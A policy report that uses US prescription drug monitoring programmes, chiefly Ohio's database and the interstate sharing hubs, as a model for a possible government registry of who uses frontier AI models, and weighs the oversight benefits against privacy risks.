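# Prescription monitoring programmes as a model for a government registry of frontier AI access

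## Prescription monitoring and the idea of a registry of AI access

A prescription monitoring programme (PDMP or PMP in American sources) is a database, run by a US state, of the controlled drugs that pharmacies there have dispensed. Doctors and pharmacists search it before they prescribe or dispense a drug, licensing boards search it when they investigate a doctor or pharmacist, and in most states the police can access it under certain conditions. According to the *PDMP Administrators' Orientation Guide* (2024), a handbook for the officials who manage these programmes, fifty states, the District of Columbia and three territories now run one.

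A government could in principle keep a similar record of who uses the most capable AI models, how much and for what. Such a registry is hypothetical, but the oldest of the drug databases dates from 1939. These databases provide decades of evidence on what happens when a government records the use of something dangerous, most of it lawful, to find the small part that is unlawful.

### Controlled drugs and the patient with ten doctors

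A controlled drug is one that the law places in a schedule because people can abuse it. US federal law has five schedules, and a drug's place depends on its accepted medical use and its potential for abuse or dependence, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Drug Scheduling*. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD, which doctors cannot prescribe. Schedule II holds the most dangerous drugs that doctors can prescribe, including oxycodone, fentanyl, methadone, Adderall and Ritalin. The drugs become less dangerous with each later schedule. Ketamine and anabolic steroids are in Schedule III, Valium and Xanax in Schedule IV, and some cough medicines with a little codeine in Schedule V. Prescription monitoring concerns Schedules II to V.

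In an ordinary sale, a prescriber, usually a doctor, decides that the patient needs the drug, and a pharmacist checks the prescription and dispenses it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is mainly responsible for this, but the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility", and a pharmacist who knowingly fills a sham prescription is subject to the same penalties as the doctor who wrote it.

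Without shared records, neither of them could see all of a patient's prescriptions. A doctor knew only what he or she had prescribed and what the patient mentioned. A patient could take the same complaint to several doctors, fill each prescription at a different pharmacy, and pay cash to keep the purchases out of an insurer's files. This is usually called doctor shopping.

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, McDonald and Carlson (2013) made the first national estimate of how common doctor shopping for opioids was. They obtained records of 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that about 37,000 US pharmacies dispensed in 2008, with each patient's prescriptions linked under an anonymous code, and counted how many different prescribers each patient used over ten months. If all patients had been alike and had seen new doctors at random times, about 19,000 people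 would have had more than five prescribers, but 359,000 did. A model with three kinds of patient fitted the counts closely, and the most extreme kind made up 0.7% of opioid buyers. These people obtained, on average, 32 opioid prescriptions from 10 prescribers in the year.

McDonald and Carlson warn against reading that 0.7% as a list of drug abusers. They had no diagnoses, and they write that very few of these patients can be classed with certainty as diverting drugs from medical to illicit use. Some were presumably ill people with badly coordinated care. A cut-off such as "more than five prescribers a year" misclassified large numbers of patients wherever they set it.

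The extreme group also accounted for only 4% of the opioids dispensed, by weight. Much misuse involves drugs that change hands after a pharmacy has dispensed them, and a database of dispensing does not record those transfers. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2018) cites survey figures for 2016 in which 53% of people who misused prescription painkillers had got them from a friend or relative, as a gift, by purchase or by theft.

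### From paper copies to databases

New York tried first. From 1918 its doctors had to write larger prescriptions for heroin, cocaine, morphine, opium or codeine on serially numbered state forms, and the pharmacy had to send a copy to the health department within 24 hours. The state dropped the scheme after three years. (The Congressional Research Service dates New York's first compulsory forms a little earlier, to a law of 1914.)

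California's programme, which began in 1939 under a new Bureau of Narcotic Enforcement, is the oldest to have run without a break. It used forms in triplicate. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the pharmacist posted the third to the state. Nine states had programmes by 1989. According to the *PDMP Administrators’ Orientation Guide*, all of them were tools for enforcing drug laws, covered only Schedule II drugs, and allowed up to 30 days for the paper forms to arrive, after which someone had to type in the data. Studies reviewed by the Congressional Research Service found that many doctors never ordered the forms, and so could not prescribe the drugs even to patients who needed them. Opponents challenged a second New York programme, set up under a 1972 law, but the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to collect the records.

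In 1990 Oklahoma passed a law requiring pharmacies to send the data electronically, straight to the state. This eliminated the printing and typing and made a programme cheap enough for other states to consider. Nevada widened the scope in 1995 by collecting data on Schedules II to V, because people looking for drugs to divert had noticed which ones the states were monitoring and had moved to the others.

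Federal money drove the later expansion. Congress created the Harold Rogers grant for state programmes in 2002, and the Department of Justice began running it in 2003. The states and territories set up 27 programmes between 2000 and 2010, bringing the total to 44. Missouri was the last state to adopt one. A small number of lawmakers there resisted for years because they feared misuse of patients' data, the Southeast Missourian reported, and St. Louis County ran its own programme for eight years in the absence of a state one. The state passed its law in 2021, and the database went live statewide on 13 December 2023, according to the Joint Oversight Task Force for Prescription Drug Monitoring's *Missouri PDMP Update*. In a concession to the sceptics, Missouri's records may be used only for patient care, and the state may not share them with the police.

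### How companies sell access to frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Customers who pay for a closed one, such as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, send requests over the internet and receive answers, but do not get a copy of the model. It stays on computers owned or rented by the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Every use therefore leaves a trace with somebody. Who holds that trace, and how much they know about the person typing, depends on how the customer bought access.

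The simplest way to access a frontier model is through a chat account. A person signs up on a website or in an app, perhaps pays a monthly fee, and types. The customer, who holds the account and pays, is usually also the end user, who writes the requests. But when an employer buys accounts for its staff, the employer is the customer and the staff are the end users.

Programming access makes it even harder for the provider to know who is using the model. The customer's software sends requests to the model directly, and the provider bills by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose a company builds a legal research tool on the model and sells it to law firms. The provider has an account in the toolmaker's name and a count of tokens, but it may not know which law firm asked a question, let alone which clerk.

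Customers can also buy through a cloud platform, where they rent the model alongside storage and computing power and the cloud company bills them. Amazon's Bedrock is one such platform, and Quartz (2026) reported that it would be one route to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Resellers also buy access and sell it on, with or without the provider's permission. Unlike the name on a prescription bottle, which is the patient's, the name on an AI account can be two or three businesses away from the person using the model.

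### What an access registry would be

In this report, an access registry means a government database that would record the customer, volume and purpose of frontier model use.

The customer field would hold the account holder's verified identity. The volume field would hold a count of tokens, perhaps by model and by month, which providers that bill by the token already have to keep. Both are metadata, meaning facts about who used a model, when and how much. Purpose is harder to record. The provider can ask customers to declare a purpose, but then the registry holds whatever they chose to write. Or the provider can infer the purpose from the content, meaning the prompts and answers, but then a person or program has to read them.

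Prescription databases largely avoid this choice because a doctor has vouched for a medical purpose before any record exists. Doctors can be deceived. McDonald and Carlson note that doctor shoppers present false symptoms and sometimes falsified scan reports. Every one of their prescriptions therefore comes with a plausible diagnosis. Still, a named professional has examined the patient and decided to prescribe, and nobody has an equivalent role in the ordinary sale of AI access.

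A register of AI models is a much more developed idea than a registry of access, and the two are easy to confuse. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) would require developers to register large models with the government and make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered one. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) set out a design in *AI Model Registries*. Before releasing a model, its developer would report details such as its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security and its test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Fines would be a percentage of the developer's turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. China already requires developers of certain algorithms to file with a national register, and the EU's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems. These registers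 list products and the companies behind them, so they are closer to a list of approved medicines than to a record of who took them. The fields that McKernon and colleagues recommend do not include customers.

No published proposal for overseeing AI appears to use prescription monitoring as its model. McKernon and colleagues draw instead on registers of food and drug manufacturers, industrial chemicals, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. The pathogen register, the US Federal Select Agent Program, is the closest to an access registry because organisations must disclose who has access to each agent. Other proposals, such as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), would check the identity of customers who rent computing power, but renting computing power is different from using a finished model.

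The US government briefly held something like the first field. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", but Quartz reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer". On either account, the government had the names. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it also received figures on how much each company used the models, or for what. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

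### Why a government might want one, and why it might not

The best reason to go further is that each provider sees only its own traffic. A customer banned by one provider can open an account with another. Someone planning a cyberattack could ask one company's model to find a flaw in some software and another company's model to write code that exploits it, and each request might pass for routine security work. This is similar to doctor shopping. Only someone with records from all the providers could notice the pattern.

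McDonald and Carlson could measure doctor shopping because a data company had already gathered records from three quarters of the country's retail pharmacies. Nobody seems to have pooled AI providers' logs in the same way, so we don't know how often the AI equivalent happens or how large a gap a registry would close. Volume is also a weaker signal of misuse for AI than for opioids. Thirty-two opioid prescriptions in a year is a reason to telephone the patient's doctors, but a customer who uses a billion tokens in a month may just run a call centre.

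The strongest argument against the registry is that it would record what people ask and think. The law professor Jennifer Oliva points out in *Expecting Medication Surveillance* (2024) that a reader can often infer a person's illness from the list of drugs in their prescription records. A file of prompts would require no such inference, since people state their symptoms, legal troubles and unfinished arguments in plain words. Even an entry giving only the purpose of use could reveal a good deal if it read "asylum application" or "divorce".

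A defender of the registry can answer that it should hold only metadata, with purposes recorded in broad categories. That would help at first, but the drug databases also started narrow. They began with Schedule II, and by Oliva's count 45 programmes now monitor everything from Schedule II to Schedule V, while 37 also cover drugs that are not controlled at all. Nebraska collects every prescription that its pharmacies dispense. States can often add a drug by amending a rule, without a new statute. Nevada had a good reason to widen its programme in 1995, because people were switching to drugs that nobody tracked. A registry of AI metadata would come under the same pressure the first time someone did serious harm from an account with an ordinary name, a modest volume of use and a harmless declared purpose, and the obvious next step would be to request the prompts.

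## How a dispensed prescription becomes a record in a state database

Ohio's database, the Ohio Automated Rx Reporting System (OARRS), is a convenient example because the state publishes its rules, its alert thresholds and many of the mistakes that pharmacies make. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy, which licenses the state's pharmacies, has run OARRS since 2006. The board's *2024-2025 Biennial Report* counts 496.2 million patient queries in 2025, up from 5.39 million in 2012. The 2025 total is about forty queries per resident, so software must be running most of them. More than 95% of Ohio's prescribers now reach OARRS through the electronic systems they already use at work.

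Suppose a patient with hip arthritis sees a doctor in Columbus, who prescribes 60 tablets of oxycodone 10 mg, a 15-day supply at one tablet four times a day. A pharmacist hands over the tablets on 1 September 2026.

### What the pharmacy sends

The pharmacy must now send the state a dispensing record. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Information required for submission* (2025), a rule in force since 1 July 2026, lists 36 items for it, some of which apply only to animals or to unusual cases. For this invented patient, the main ones would look like this:

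| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Full name, home address, telephone number, date of birth, gender |
| Prescriber | Full name and registration number with the Drug Enforcement Administration |
| Pharmacy | Name, address, telephone number, registration number |
| Drug | National code for the product, here oxycodone 10 mg tablets |
| Quantity | 60 prescribed, 60 dispensed |
| Days' supply | 15 |
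| Dates | Prescribed and dispensed on 1 September |
| New or refill | New |
| Payment | Commercial insurance |
| Diagnosis | M16.5, a code for one kind of arthritis of the hip |

A cash sale reaches the state like any other, and the payment entry marks it as cash.

The pharmacy's software puts the items into a format that an industry body, the American Society for Automation in Pharmacy (ASAP), maintains for prescription monitoring programmes. Each item has a code, such as PAT18 for the patient's date of birth and DSP10 for the days' supply in version 5.0. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's guide for pharmacies (2026) lists some items as optional, including an identity number for anyone who collects the drug for the patient.

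States change versions at different times. Ohio set 1 July 2026 as the date for moving from version 4.2A to 5.0, with up to six months' grace for pharmacies that had made a reasonable attempt to switch. California accepts only version 4.2B, according to the California Department of Justice's web page on its programme, *Controlled Substance Utilization Review and Evaluation System*.

### Deadlines and corrections

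An Ohio pharmacy must report a prescription within 24 hours of dispensing it, according to the autumn issue of the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Ohio Automated Rx Reporting System (OARRS) E-Newsletter* (2025). California allows one working day. If an Ohio pharmacy dispenses nothing reportable on a given day, it must file a "zero report" saying so, under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Frequency requirements for submitting drug database information* (2025). Zero reports let the board distinguish a pharmacy with nothing to report from one that has stopped reporting. A computer can compare the day's filings with the list of pharmacies, and staff can contact those that did not file.

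According to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a prescription should be visible to doctors within a few days of dispensing, once the board has processed it. A patient who visits two doctors on the same afternoon can therefore get a prescription from each without either doctor seeing the other's. Faster reporting is possible, since Ohio's medical marijuana dispensaries must report sales to the same database within five minutes.

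OARRS rejects a record that contains certain errors and returns it to the pharmacy, and the prescription stays off the patient's report until the pharmacy fixes it. Other errors get through because the system accepts the incorrect entry as valid. Gralise, a brand of the non-opioid drug gabapentin, comes in a starter pack of 78 tablets that pharmacists must dispense whole, so the correct quantity is 1. Pharmacies have often entered 78, which OARRS counts as 78 packs, or 6,084 tablets (Ohio Board of Pharmacy, *Ohio Automated Rx Reporting System (OARRS) E-Newsletter*, winter issue, 2025).

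Only the pharmacy can correct such an error, even if a doctor notices it. A pharmacy that discovers a false entry has 24 hours to tell the Ohio Board of Pharmacy and seven days to send the correct one, under the rule reproduced in the board's *Business Impact Analysis* (2024).

### Matching records to one person

OARRS has traditionally not collected a unique number for each patient, such as a driving licence or social security number. A doctor searches by name, date of birth and postal code, and can add an address or telephone number. The software then finds the prescriptions that probably belong to that person. In about 3% of requests, it finds prescriptions that might be someone else's, and the board's staff review the report before releasing it.

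The software can mistakenly merge two people's records, most often those of twins or of a father and son who share a name and a house. This can make an innocent patient appear to be collecting opioids from several doctors. The software can also split one person's record in two because a pharmacy typed a nickname or someone put "check ID" in the name field, which can hide a patient who is collecting opioids this way. The board warns that bad data may lead a doctor to dismiss a patient. A pharmacy can also attribute a prescription to the wrong doctor by picking the wrong name from a list, and that doctor's employer may take disciplinary action.

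More identifying data would make matching easier. The board proposed in 2024 to collect the last four digits of each patient's social security number, along with race and ethnicity, and ASAP 5.0 has an optional field for a patient's identity number. But each extra identifier makes a leak more damaging. A registry of AI access would face the same trade-off, and matching would be harder because many of the customers would be companies with subsidiaries and several accounts.

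### What the two doctors see

Opioids differ in strength, so doctors convert them to a common unit, the morphine milligram equivalent (MME). OARRS uses conversion factors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and the factor for oxycodone is 1.5. The first prescription works out as:

10 mg × 60 tablets ÷ 15 days × 1.5 = 60 MME a day

On 8 September the patient breaks a wrist and sees a second doctor, without mentioning the first. She prescribes 28 tablets of oxycodone 5 mg, four a day for a week:

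5 mg × 28 tablets ÷ 7 days × 1.5 = 30 MME a day

For that week the patient has 90 MME a day available. Without the database, neither doctor has reason to calculate that total, because the first knows only of the 60 MME and the second only of the 30 MME. The second doctor's prescription looks ordinary and is at the limit that Ohio's rules generally allow for acute pain.

With the database, the second doctor can check the patient's report before she prescribes. It lists the tablets dispensed on 1 September, with contact details for the first doctor and the pharmacy. She can see that her prescription would bring the total to 90. She might call the first doctor, choose another painkiller, or decide that a broken wrist justifies the extra dose for a week. The first doctor learns of the second prescription only when he next searches the database, perhaps before writing a new prescription in mid-September,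 unless the board alerts him sooner.

The report also carries automatic alerts, but they help little here. Since August 2025 an alert has appeared when a patient's daily opioid dose exceeds 50 MME, according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Coming Soon! New OARRS Features Aim to Improve Patient Care* (2025). The first prescription alone exceeds that level, so the alert would be on the report before the second doctor prescribed anything, and it would look the same at 90 MME. A separate alert for patients with several prescribers starts at three, and this patient has two. The second doctor therefore has to read the list of prescriptions and add up the doses to notice the overlap.

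The total also depends on what the first pharmacy entered. If it had entered 30 days' supply by mistake, the first prescription would be calculated as 30 MME a day, the combined total would appear as 60 MME, and there would be no dose alert.

### Who may search, and for how long

The Ohio Revised Code's *Information provided from drug database* (2026) lists everyone who may receive records, in 26 numbered paragraphs. A prescriber must certify that the search is for treating a current patient or one referred by another doctor, and a pharmacist must certify something similar. Both can authorise assistants to search on their behalf. The list also includes licensing boards, police officers with an active investigation, the state's Medicaid director, judges of drug courts, coroners, and hospital committees that review doctors' work.

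Patients can also request a report, but they must collect it in person at the board's office in Columbus and show photo identification, under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Access and Statistics of Drug Database Information* (2025). A doctor may go through the report with a patient but may not hand over a copy.

Users may not look up themselves, a colleague, a relative or a neighbour, and the board keeps a record of everyone who requests information. Programmes may receive few requests from outside ordinary care. According to the State of Oregon's *4th Quarter 2025 Report*, Oregon's programme handled 58 special requests in the last three months of 2025: 39 from healthcare boards, 11 for patient records and 8 from law enforcement.

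Ohio keeps records for at least five years. The Ohio Revised Code's *Retention and purging of drug database information* (2017) then requires the board to destroy anything that identifies a patient, with two exceptions. A police force or licensing body can ask the board in writing to keep information longer, and the board can also choose to keep it if it considers this necessary for an investigation or public health. The second exception is broad enough that a patient could not count on the information being destroyed after five years.

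### What the state looks for

States also analyse the records. The classic target is the multiple-provider episode, in which one patient obtains controlled drugs from more than a set number of prescribers and pharmacies in a set period. The number of episodes found depends heavily on the thresholds and period chosen.

Until August 2025, Ohio had two alerts that each covered a two-year period, one for patients with opioid or sedative prescriptions from five or more prescribers and the other for patients who had used four or more pharmacies. It replaced them with a single alert for patients who receive controlled drugs from at least three prescribers and at least three dispensers within 90 days. The shorter period should avoid flagging many chronically ill people who have moved house or changed clinics. It should still catch most of the extreme group that McDonald and Carlson found, as long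 as they use several pharmacies. But a patient who sees a new doctor every 45 days could see 16 in two years without triggering the alert, and a patient who fills every prescription at the same pharmacy would not trigger it however many doctors they saw. The board's announcement cites no study for either set of thresholds.

The board says an alert is meant to prompt a conversation and does not mean a patient or doctor has done anything wrong. But the same records can start an investigation. The Ohio Revised Code's *Board review of drug database for violations of law* requires the board to review the data and, if it finds that someone may have broken the law, to notify the police or the relevant licensing body and supply the information they need. The statute sets no threshold for this.

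A report that a programme sends without being asked is called an unsolicited report. Ohio law allows the board to send these to prescribers and pharmacists, so it could tell the first doctor about the broken wrist. Route Fifty's *In opioid epidemic, states intensify prescription drug monitoring* (2018) described a growing number of states sending such reports to doctors, pharmacists and police when patients received dangerously high doses, took opioids for too long or combined them with sedatives. The PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center's *PDMP Model Act 2020* (2020), a template law from programme administrators, defines unsolicited reports more narrowly, as only those sent to a practitioner or pharmacist.

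States can publish statistics from their databases without identifying anyone. Ohio's statistics show that the number of patients receiving opioids fell from 3.05 million in 2012 to 1.45 million in 2025, and the average daily dose per prescription fell from about 48 to 32 morphine milligram equivalents (MME). They also show that ketamine prescriptions rose from 9,684 in 2022 to 25,010 in 2025. The West Virginia Board of Pharmacy (2026) tracks the share of patients who average more than 90 MME a day, which fell from 5.7% in 2018 to 4.5% in 2025. A federal drug-trafficking programme has assembled prescribing data from 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, covering 99% of the US population, according to the PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center's *Resources*.

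This part of the system may be the easiest to defend in a registry of AI use. A government would need only totals from the companies, not users' names, to measure how quickly some kind of use was growing.

### What the record leaves out

Ohio pharmacies do not report drugs for inpatients, including people in hospitals, nursing homes, detoxification centres and prisons. Doctors also do not report injections given in the office. The Model Act makes a similar exclusion by defining dispensing as supplying a drug for use away from the premises. Presumably this is because a patient who takes each dose in front of a nurse has no supply to sell or share.

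Methadone clinics are a more serious gap, because their patients are being treated for opioid addiction and a second opioid could kill them. A federal confidentiality rule, 42 CFR Part 2, gives addiction treatment records extra protection so that people are not afraid to seek treatment. Under that rule, Ohio's clinics send patient information to a separate central registry. The state's mental health department can pass the information to OARRS, where doctors, pharmacists, coroners and the director of health may see it, but the police may not. Federal privacy rules also stop doctors from reporting addiction drugs that they hand directly to patients, although pharmacies report the same drugs when they fill a prescription.

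Animals receive controlled drugs too, and a person can divert a dog's painkillers. An Ohio pharmacy that fills a veterinary prescription must report it, along with the names of the animal and its owner, but a vet who supplies the drug from a clinic is exempt. California requires vets to report within seven days.

State databases partly cover federal dispensing. The Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the armed forces, reports to them. Other federal records may be held elsewhere, since Ohio law lets the board answer requests from doctors and pharmacists who take part in a monitoring programme run by a federal agency.

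Rules for reporting drugs supplied in clinical trials vary. The Model Act exempts researchers from reporting drugs they supply to their subjects in an approved study. Ohio requires a report whenever a trial patient takes the drug home. The report has eleven zeros in place of the drug code, so a doctor can see that the patient is in a trial but not which drug the patient is taking.

A California law signed in October 2025 forbids pharmacies from reporting two drugs to the state database: testosterone, which some people take for gender transition, and mifepristone, which is used in abortions. Testosterone is a controlled drug, so it would otherwise be recorded. Monitoring programmes have mostly grown over the years, but a legislature can narrow them when it decides that the records endanger patients.

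The database misses stolen, shared and street drugs, and it cannot show whether the patient took what the pharmacy dispensed. Ohio's board defines the daily dose on a report as the amount a patient "currently has access to". The record would be the same whether the patient in the example took 90 MME a day, left the second bottle unopened or sold it.

### The diagnosis field

The diagnosis code is the closest these records come to stating a prescription's purpose. Ohio requires doctors to put an International Classification of Diseases code on every outpatient prescription for a controlled drug, and the pharmacy must report at least the first four characters. Dentists give a procedure code instead, and vets are exempt. Tennessee has required a diagnosis code since January 2019, according to the software company QS/1's *Tennessee PMP*. There seems to be no published count of other states with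 this requirement.

A diagnosis code contains fairly little information. Its first four characters can identify a break at the upper end of the thigh bone, for instance, but not which leg is broken. The doctor chooses the code and the pharmacy copies it, so any false diagnosis is copied into the record.

Even getting the code into the database has proved difficult. If the doctor leaves it out, the pharmacy enters "NC" and can still complete the report. If the pharmacy sends two codes, OARRS cannot read them and displays "INVALID". *Diagnosis Codes on Controlled Substance Prescriptions*, guidance sent to Ohio doctors and nurses in April 2026, reminded them that omitting the code could lead to disciplinary action. It also explained why some who had supplied codes could not find them in OARRS. Sometimes the doctor's software never sent the code to the pharmacy, and sometimes the code arrived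 in a field for general notes and the pharmacy did not report it.

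## How states share records without a national database

Suppose the Ohio patient with the broken wrist had seen the second doctor in Pittsburgh. Ohio's database would hold the first prescription and Pennsylvania's would hold the second, so neither doctor could see both without querying the other state's database. The United States has about fifty of these databases and no national one. Two systems called sharing hubs pass queries and answers between them.

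### Why there is no national file

States license doctors and pharmacists, and the early programmes grew out of state drug laws. The federal government later paid the states to build databases instead of building its own. The Department of Justice gave grants, and a 2005 law created more from the health department, according to SAMHSA, the federal agency for addiction and mental health. The SUPPORT Act has required every state to have a programme since 2018, as ASAP (2022) noted. The grants and the Act both left the records with the states.

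In January 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tried to get the effect of a national database without creating one. It proposed that doctors who prescribe controlled drugs remotely, to patients they have never examined in person, should have to check the databases of all fifty states. This requirement would have started after three years, to allow time to develop a nationwide search system, according to Nixon Peabody's *DEA announces proposed regulations on telemedicine prescribing of controlled substances*. Critics quoted by HealthLeaders called the checks too burdensome without a national database.

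In its final rule *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the DEA dropped a proposed nationwide check of prescription records as "impracticable". Doctors who prescribe under the rule must instead check the records of their own state, the patient's state, every state that has a reciprocity agreement with either, and any state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription.

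### How the hubs began

States began exchanging records electronically in 2010, according to the PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center's *Interstate PDMP Access and Data Sharing Alignment* (2021). Linking every pair of the fifty states directly would take 1,225 connections (50 × 49 ÷ 2), but with a hub each state needs only one.

From 2004 to 2011, a small group of states wrote the requirements for a system for sharing prescription records across state lines. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, the part of the Department of Justice that funds the state programmes, paid for the work. Both of today's hubs grew out of those documents, according to the PMIX Standards Organization (2022). The organization maintains a common format for the exchange but has no authority over any state's system.

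The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) owns PMP InterConnect. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Central hub to monitor 'doctor shopping'* reported that NABP developed it with an unrestricted grant from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. NABP says in *PMP InterConnect* that it now covers all the costs from its own revenues and reserves, and that a committee of state programme representatives governs the hub. The Bureau of Justice Assistance funds the other hub, RxCheck, which state representatives also oversee.

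### A query from Connecticut to Kentucky

Suppose a patient has moved from Lexington, Kentucky, to Hartford, Connecticut, and asks a new doctor for oxycodone. The doctor has no account in Kentucky, so she signs in to Connecticut's system and requests the patient's records from both states. Connecticut's system sends the request for Kentucky's records to RxCheck, the only hub that connects the two states.

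The request includes the doctor's role as well as the patient's details. RxCheck can verify the doctor against her DEA number, national provider number and state licence number, according to its published overview. Role names come from a national list, so "physician" means the same thing in both states.

A state that receives a request for records answers it according to its own rules. Its administrator selects partner states one at a time, then selects which roles in each state may request records. RxCheck's *Interstate Data-Sharing*, a page of the manual for administrators, gives an example in which doctors and pharmacists in Florida can get records from the answering state, but optometrists and homeopaths there cannot.

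If the doctor's role is on Kentucky's list, Kentucky's system searches its own database and returns what it finds. The reply is encrypted end to end to keep anyone from reading it in transit. If she queries several states at once, RxCheck can combine their results in one response.

Neither hub is meant to store prescriptions centrally. NABP states that PMP InterConnect "does not house any data", and RxCheck leaves ownership and control of the records with the states. But RxCheck does keep traffic logs, which administrators can search and export, according to its *Functionality of the RxConsole Application*. The PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center recommends that each state keep its own log of every out-of-state request, with the time and the identities of the requester and the patient. Such a log helps catch snooping, but it is also sensitive because it shows which doctors a patient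 has been seeing.

### Whom Connecticut can reach

The State of Connecticut's *Interstate Data Sharing* lists the state's partners and the hub that each one uses:

| Connection | States |
|---|---|
| PMP InterConnect only | 33, including Massachusetts, Florida, Ohio and Texas |
| RxCheck only | Kentucky, Nebraska, Utah |
| Both hubs | Illinois, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Washington |
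| Not sharing | California, Hawaii, Mississippi, Missouri, Oregon, Tennessee, Wisconsin |

Connecticut can also reach Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the Military Health System. The page's first sentence gives 39 partner states, but the lists add up to 42. Thirty-nine of them use PMP InterConnect, so perhaps nobody updated the sentence to include the three that use only RxCheck.

The seven missing states are absent for different reasons. Missouri's law forbids sharing with other states. California shares only with the Veterans Health Administration, according to NABP, although in 2021 it was reportedly working towards sharing with other states. Oregon had only five partners in 2021, and Hawaii had eight. But Tennessee had 31, Mississippi 30 and Wisconsin 26, so these three were willing to share with many others. Connecticut does not explain their absence. They are all far away, and states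 tend to connect to their neighbours first. In 2021, 38 programmes shared with every state on their border, while only five shared with more than three quarters of the other programmes.

These lists will matter more once the DEA's rule takes effect. If an ordinary sharing arrangement counts as a reciprocity agreement, a Connecticut doctor who prescribes remotely will have to check the records of more than forty states, which is close to the national check the agency abandoned.

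### What crosses a state line

Two states can be partners and still exchange very little. The PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center counted how many of the 54 programmes allowed each kind of user to see records, first within the state and then from another state:

| User | Within the state | From another state |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 54 | 52 |
| Pharmacists and other dispensers | 54 | 45 |
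| Licensing boards | 51 | 28 |
| State police | 51 | 26 |
| Patients | 45 | 22 |
| Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes | 37 | 10 |
| State health departments | 28 | 5 |

Counts from January 2021 show that states readily shared prescription records with doctors in other states but were much less willing to share them with those states' officials. A licensing board investigating a doctor near a state border could often see only the prescriptions filled in its own state. These limits restrict the federal government less than the states because federal subpoenas can override them.

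Programmes also differ in which drugs they cover. Nine at that time left out Schedule V drugs, so a patient's codeine cough medicine would appear in one state's reply but not in another's. Fourteen tracked gabapentin, which is not a federally controlled drug. A doctor who gets an empty reply therefore can't be sure whether the patient received no such drugs or the state didn't record them. The reply may also be out of date. Most programmes required pharmacies to report by the next business day, but one allowed them 14 days.

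Retention rules limit how far back shared records can go. Ohio keeps records for at least five years, while Missouri deletes them after three. Report layouts also vary by state, and doctors have complained that out-of-state reports lack fields they are used to and take longer to read. The training centre wants every state to use the same fields in the same order, but it can only recommend this.

### Missouri

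Missouri is the clearest case of a state that refused to take part, but its refusal had less effect than its legislators may have wanted. During the years of debate over a state programme, 75 municipalities joined St. Louis County's substitute database, the Southeast Missourian reported, and most of the state's healthcare providers were using it before the state had its own. By January 2021 the county was also exchanging records with 13 other programmes, including those of seven of Missouri's eight neighbours.

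Missouri's law, which finally passed in 2021, reflects the sceptics' worries. According to the Missouri PDMP, it sets out exactly which facts a pharmacy must send, and officials cannot add to them without a new law. It covers only Schedule II to IV drugs, exempts vets, and does not require doctors to check the database before they prescribe. Pharmacies outside the state do not have to report, even if they supply patients in Missouri.

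Missouri's design is less private than Ohio's in at least one respect, because it collects an identity number for each patient, such as a driving licence or insurance number, which Ohio has traditionally not done.

When the state programme replaced the county's, doctors gained records from the parts of Missouri that had never joined, but lost records from other states because of the ban on sharing. The Missouri State Medical Association told its members that they could register directly with each state they regularly searched, and warned that Illinois requires an Illinois controlled-substance licence for this. St. Louis lies across the Mississippi from Illinois, and Kansas City spreads into Kansas. Doctors in either city may find it harder to see records from a pharmacy ten minutes away in the neighbouring state than from one at the far end of Missouri.

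The law has a real benefit, since a record that never leaves the state cannot end up in another state's police files. But the legislature could have kept most of that benefit by answering out-of-state requests only from doctors and pharmacists, as the hubs allow.

### Federal agencies

The federal government's own hospitals and pharmacies were slow to join. In January 2021, 34 of the 54 programmes received records from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Eighteen received them from the Indian Health Service and seven from the Department of Defense.

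The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) changed its rules in 2013 so that it could share records with state prescription monitoring programmes, but its pharmacies were not reporting to every state until 18 December 2023, when Missouri became the last to be added, according to a presentation by the Veterans Health Administration (2024). The VA automatically sends records shortly after midnight each night, but only for federally scheduled drugs, so states that track gabapentin do not receive VA records of it.

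The VA's access to state records comes from a 2018 federal law. The law, which PolicyRisk reproduces and summarises in *Title 38, §1730B*, makes VA clinicians authorised users of every state's programme. States may not block them or revoke their licences for searching. This may be why California, which shares records with no other state, shares them with the VA.

In May 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) proposed a rule on who may search state prescription monitoring databases on a clinician's behalf. According to PolicyRisk's *VA Expands Access to State Drug Monitoring Data* (2026), these "delegates" would include nurses, technical support staff, some researchers and contractors, and automated systems. An automated system could run a search when a patient was due for an appointment or arrived at an emergency department. The rule would also require the VA to send certain information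 to the states, according to the PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center's *News & Events*.

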